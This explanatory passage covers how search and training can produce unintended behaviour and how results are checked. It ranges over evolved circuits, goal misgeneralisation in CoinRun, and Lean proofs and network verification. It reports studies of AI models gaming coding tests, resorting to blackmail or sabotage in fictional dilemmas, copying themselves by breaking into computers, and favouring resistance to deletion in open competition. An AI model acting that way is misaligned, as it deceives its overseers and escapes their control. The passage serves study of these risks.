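The tests during evolution covered two frequencies, one corner of one chip and a temperature range of about 10 °C. Outside those conditions, the results varied:

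| Change | What the circuit did |
|---|---|
| Other frequencies | Steady, correct output above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz |
| Warmer, at 43 °C | Output flickered on the 10 kHz tone |
| Colder, at 23.5 °C | Output flickered on the 1 kHz tone |
| Another corner of the same chip | Score about 7% lower |
| Another chip of the same model | Performance worse |

The circuit generalised to frequencies it had never encountered, but it did worse when the physical conditions changed, because its timing depended on properties of the silicon that vary with temperature and from place to place. These failures were mild. When Thompson moved the final population to the new corner, the previous best circuit no longer ranked first, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance.

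Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A mechanism that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly, but this works only for conditions that somebody thinks to vary.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation by losing its abilities and getting stuck, or by keeping them and pursuing a goal its builders didn't intend. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally.

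Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but the levels otherwise varied so that the agent couldn't memorise a series of moves. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

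The agent still picked up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. With the coin moved, a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. That lead might just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its 59% success rate doesn't show that it was looking for coins.

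The reward in this game was correct, so the agent's behaviour was not an exploit. It scores badly once the tests include the new situation. KataGo's trouble with rings is closer to a failure of ability, because the program still plays to win but misjudges the position.

Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of one agent had learned different things. The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which forecasts the reward. In 950 images, the critic's forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the forecast was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there. Getting the coin, reaching the wall and going right had all earned the same reward in training, and neither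 part had learned the goal of getting the coin.

A proxy like this doesn't need to match the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent scored by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

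More varied training helped, sometimes a great deal, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large region.

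To say that an agent has the wrong "goal" is a claim about its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make it precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the game:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ over *R* of *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ over *d* of *p*(τ | *d*) · η(*d*)

The first number averages over possible goals *R* the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules *d* that might be producing its moves. The weights η give the probability of each goal or rule before anyone has watched the agent. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first number is usually larger than the second. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for larger games, so calling the CoinRun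 agent goal-directed is a judgement based on watching it.

### What language models learn besides the task

Language models learn from a far wider range of data than a game-playing agent does, so they can generalise from the same training in many more ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to game coding tests also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotage.

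Their own results were different. They used reinforcement learning to train two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with flawed tests. Both models learned to game the tests, and they also did so more often than before on unfamiliar tasks, mainly those that resembled the training. But their misbehaviour scores were about zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training.

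The choice of models probably isn't the main reason, because both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on harmful examples instead. One possible reason is that these models, unlike Anthropic's, had not first been trained on documents describing ways to game the tests. Such documents might lead a model to associate gaming with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too short or too narrow. The studies differ in too many ways to tell yet which difference mattered.

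Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison. They trained models on documents discussing a specification, a written description of how the model should behave, and then did the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The examples were compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier training determined which set each model adopted.

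### Training on reasons

If examples of good behaviour don't determine which values a model learns, examples that also give reasons might narrow the possibilities. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put the models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The table shows the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different datasets, and the size of each dataset in tokens.

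| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first addition had little effect, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Training on answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better.

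The last row matters most because its training data least resembles the test. In those conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This training also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test's misbehaviour rate but did not improve the results of separate audits. Likewise, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

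Reasons might help because the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. A refusal to blackmail somebody fits both "refuse in situations that look like this one" and "don't coerce people", but an answer that explains why coercion is wrong fits the second rule better. The quality of the explanation seems to matter too. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

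Still, a model could learn to write good explanations without acting on them. The explanations in this study were part of the answers users would read, not the model's private reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues describe the value of teaching principles as their overall impression, and say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed to address blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. A likely explanation is that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had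 a different name.

The audits cover more situations than the original test, but still a limited number, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour by the models in other situations.

### The comparison with biological evolution

Natural selection favours genes that spread, but people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could likewise produce a system with aims of its own. Such a system would itself search for ways to reach an objective, which is called mesa-optimisation, and that objective might differ from the one training rewarded.

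Mesa-optimisation is a stronger claim than goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent may just have a habit of moving right, with no internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They use the comparison with evolution only to argue that a difficult goal in a complex world has many proxies that are easier to learn. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. For instance, pursuing food gives an animal much more frequent feedback than pursuing descendants would.

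Critics such as Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argue that gradient training differs too much from evolution to support conclusions about AI systems' aims. Natural selection acts on genes, and a human genome of about three billion letters is too small to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes influence what people want only indirectly, through learning over a lifetime. Gradient training adjusts the network's weights directly, in response to its behaviour on the training data. These critics think it is better compared to a person's learning during life.

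This is a good objection to using human history to estimate how often trained systems will develop aims of their own. It is weaker against underdetermination, because the CoinRun agents were trained by gradient methods and still learned the wrong goal. The evolution strategies that researchers use on language models also change the weights directly, with no genome in between, so the difference does not apply to evolutionary methods in general.

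### Breeding and open competition

In all these cases, people chose what to select for. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes such "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The systems that spread in an ecosystem are those best at persisting and getting copied.

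Digital experiments of both kinds already exist. As Lehman and colleagues explain, some researchers give their programs no fitness function and let them compete for memory or processor time. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, parasites evolved that saved effort by using other programs' copying instructions. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that hosts then became resistant and parasites of the parasites appeared, though nobody had asked for any of these developments.

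In breeding, selection may fail to rule out unwanted behaviour because no test covers it, whereas in open competition selection can favour such behaviour, for example when a system that resists deletion leaves more copies.

Müller and colleagues consider breeding the less dangerous of the two, but still not safe. One of their reasons, given in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's control over their reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken people's control over how AI reproduces. Selecting for cognitive ability doesn't necessarily have this effect, since developers can select for good behaviour at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 was more capable than earlier Claude models but did better on Kutasov and colleagues'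 tests.

*Reply to Boudry* (2026) gives their other reason, which is the first step of the underdetermination argument. Developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 typical uses has a 99% chance of missing it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that current AI development is a form of domestication, because people define the benchmarks and decide which systems to copy. He and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The disagreement is mainly about how close such systems are. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers.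 They acknowledge that this isn't yet evolution, which would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates because of them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and open competition useful but too vague to base regulation on. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks, with measurable thresholds at which regulators should step in to control copying. The assessment would examine the whole system a model runs in, because a model that cannot evolve by itself might evolve as part of a system that copies and modifies it.

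## What can be checked after the search is over?

What people can check after a search depends on what the search produced. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, which a short program can test directly. The cap set is its own certificate, meaning evidence that lets anyone check a result without trusting the process that found it. A Go program or a chatbot has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet, so accepting it means trusting how it will behave on them.

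Checking a certificate can take far less work than finding it. *Janus* gives checking times for two of AlphaEvolve's results. A computer takes less than a thousandth of a second to confirm the method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and about 0.6 seconds to confirm that 593 spheres in 11 dimensions all touch a central one without overlapping.

### From a construction to a formal proof

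Nobody can check a construction one case at a time if it is supposed to work for every size. Georgiev and colleagues faced this with the finite field Kakeya problem, which uses a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and counting wraps round to 0 after *p* − 1. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. With *p* = 5 in three dimensions, the grid has 125 points and 31 directions.

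AlphaEvolve evolved programs that build such a set for any *p*, and the evaluator scored them on many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 when *p* = 5. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement was slight.

The evaluator had only tested particular primes. Two other Google systems helped to extend the result to all the primes concerned:

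1. Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived an exact formula for the size of the set and a proof of that formula.
2. Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence in the proof.
3. AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design that makes the last step so reliable. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs from any source, trustworthy or not. AlphaProof could make any number of mistakes without harm, because the kernel would reject a faulty proof.

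In four dimensions, both the second and third steps failed. AlphaEvolve found a set of about *p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16 points, with an error on the order of *p*^1.5. Deep Think's proof connected the size of this set to elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. The number of points on such a curve varies irregularly from one prime to the next, within about 2√*p* of *p* + 1, so the size of the set had no simple exact formula.

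Georgiev and colleagues had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. A claim about the order of an error allows any constant factor, so it is consistent with every finite list of sizes. The three-dimensional proof had been long but used fairly elementary counting. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, which needed every step to rest on material already in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, so they checked it by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

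That was the limit in 2025. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

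People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. In an automated search, it acts as a flaw in the selector, and a valid proof of the wrong statement exploits that flaw. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, the best model settled 147 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a budget of $50 per attempt. The study used another team's formal statements unchanged and warns that some may not match the original conjectures.

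Even reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked one crucial set of those definitions carefully.

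A paper and its Lean code can also prove different things. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. If he is right, the code certifies the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

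Xena lists other questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, including whether it compiles. Even this can be hard to check. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Riemann hypothesis proof passed all of these checks. Its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an extra axiom could make a false statement provable.

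The checking software can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which led to a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. One defence is to run several separately written checkers, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Another is to use a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. Breitner had just written one, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis proof.

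### What clean tests show

Most systems that people keep using have no certificate, so the evidence for them is a record of tests. If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a system passes all *n* tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

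After 3,000 tests without a failure, the system could still fail as many as 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1,600 in a million.

The calculation also depends on how people choose the tests and the system:

- The tests must be independent. If 3,000 questions are rewordings of the same 30, they may reveal little more than 30 would.
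- Nobody may use the tests for selection, because of the winner's curse. Among 100 candidates that each fail once in 1,000 uses, about five will pass 3,000 tests by luck.
- Future use must resemble the tests. If 1% of real inputs are of a kind that the tests left out, and the system always fails on them, it will fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

An attacker deliberately breaks the last condition. KataGo could have won any number of ordinary games without revealing that an opponent could capture its ring-shaped groups.

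### Proving something about a network

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A typical problem is to determine whether a network that reads handwritten digits still classifies an image of a 7 as a 7 if each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. There are far too many altered images to test one by one, so a verification tool tries to prove that the answer is the same for all of them, or to find one for which it changes.

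Most tools calculate limits on what each unit can output. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the network adds the two. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the tool calculates a limit of 2 for the total. But the true maximum is 1, because at least one unit is always at zero. To prove that the total stays below 1.5, the tool can split the problem into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. One unit is zero throughout each half, so the limit falls to 1.

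Each unit that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so fifty such units can give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. Good tools calculate tighter limits, so they need fewer splits.

An annual competition measures the progress of tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe the two latest rounds, both won by the tool α,β-CROWN. The smaller networks in the competition include ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. One of the largest is VGG-16,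 an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

The tools may not be able to answer every question about a network included in the competition. The time limits for all the questions in one benchmark add up to at most six hours. A proof about an image classifier usually covers small changes to one image, not every photograph the classifier might be given. For larger networks, one of the 2025 tools used a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

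When a tool finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply comparable evidence, and the competition's organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. The scoring discourages guesses by giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

Rounding is another problem, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it satisfies every condition, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof isn't refuted. When an output is very close to a boundary, the verdict can depend on which software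 runs the network.

Leading language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, thousands of times as many as VGG-16. Faster tools would not be enough to verify them, because a tool can only prove a property that somebody has written as a formula. It is easy to write a formula for "the answer is still 7", but nobody knows how to write one for "the advice is honest".

### Verifiers that learn

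A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead train a network to check arguments. Training rewards one network, the prover, for convincing a second network, the verifier, and rewards the verifier for reaching the right decision. Because the prover is rewarded even for convincing the verifier of something false, the verifier does best by accepting only arguments it can check.

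In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in one role for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepted, and in the other for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure judged the solutions from the first role more accurately.

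In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. It was trained on proofs that experts had scored, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's.

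The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings itself, so the rise is weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

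The verifier then served as the reward for a proof generator. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the honesty of the self-assessment, so the generator could get a higher reward by admitting an error than by denying it.

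As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the reported errors. A proof with enough confirmed reports got the lowest score in those reports, and one with no confirmed errors got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. In spot checks, its scores agreed well with experts' scores.

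For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These grades are good independent evidence that the verifier was useful, although AI systems have since solved far harder problems.

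Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than passing Lean's kernel, because the checks can all miss the same error. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching an error, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one at catching it, and training the generator against the verifier favours proofs that contain it.

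### Models' reports on their own proposals

Asking the generator how good its candidates are would take less work. Pan, Zhou and Hu tested this approach in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), using a setting where they could grade every answer. In the online game Contexto, a player guesses a hidden word and learns where each guess ranks among tens of thousands of words by similarity to the hidden one. Pan and colleagues had language models play as part of an evolutionary search. With each guess, the model gave its reason for choosing the word and the probability that the word would rank in the top 100.

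| Model | Average stated probability | Share that reached the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models' stated probabilities of success were 4.8 to 9.3 times too high, but proposals with higher stated probabilities still tended to rank better. Gemma's probabilities best separated its better proposals from its worse ones, although they were also the furthest from the actual success rates.

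Each prompt for a variation also included the parent's stated reason. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps with the original reason, an unrelated one, meaningless filler or nothing at all. The results didn't differ detectably, and any benefit of the original reason was at most about 250 ranks. Selection didn't improve the reports either, since surviving candidates' reports were no more accurate than those of the rest, and accuracy did not pass from parents to offspring.

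The study covers one word game and three fairly small models, so larger models writing code may do better. The models also gave each reason after choosing the words, so the experiment couldn't test whether reasoning beforehand helps. Pan and colleagues warn that once a report affects selection, as it would if accurate reports were rewarded, it becomes a target that the search may learn to exploit.

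### Checking against real results

Some candidates need a long physical test or simulation. According to *Janus*, testing a fast-charging method on real battery cells for 100 cycles takes about four days. Simulating five seconds of traffic in a large data centre takes 11 to 27 hours. Doing this for each of thousands of candidates would take too long, so Janus relies on stand-in evaluators.

A fixed model used in place of measurements can mislead the search. In one demonstration, a model trained on variants of a fluorescent protein guided a search for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the model's scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

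Besides revising its stand-ins, Janus uses them only to decide which candidates get the real evaluation. A candidate must pass that evaluation before it can become a parent or count as the best so far. Janus also evaluates some candidates without ranking them first, because all the stand-ins might undervalue a good one.

The table compares Janus with a search that evolves only the candidates. It gives the number of real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

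| Task | Simpler search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Separating light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Stocking and delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, but it ranged from 17% to 83%, and each method ran only three times per task. The "real" evaluations in these experiments were simulations, so although the method protects against errors in the stand-ins, a candidate that exploits a flaw in the simulator would still pass.

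### Matching the check to the task

| Form of checking | Where it works | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the object directly | Graphs, packings, schedules, multiplication methods | The rules in the checking program |
| Formal proof | Mathematics, and programs with an exact specification | That the formal statement is the intended one |
| Network verification | Small controllers and classifiers, over a defined range of inputs | The tool, the rounding and the choice of range |
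| Random tests | Systems whose future inputs resemble past ones | That this resemblance lasts |
| A learned verifier | Written arguments that experts can grade | That the generator hasn't found a blind spot |
| Physical measurement | Batteries, chips, proteins | That conditions in use match those in the laboratory |

None of these checks guarantees in general that a GAN's output matches the distribution of its data, because a generator can pass every efficient test without having learned that distribution.

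Sometimes people can check each output as it arrives instead of trusting a system on future inputs. For example, the evolved neural network for running electricity grids sometimes fails to find a workable solution. An operator can test each solution against the grid's equations and switch to a slower conventional method whenever the solution breaks a limit. The network's failure rate then affects how much time it saves, but not whether an unworkable solution reaches the grid. Similarly, a model that writes Lean proofs is useful however often it fails, because Lean can check each proof. The check must be quick enough to run every time and cover everything that matters, which is possible for a power grid's limits but not for a chatbot's medical advice.
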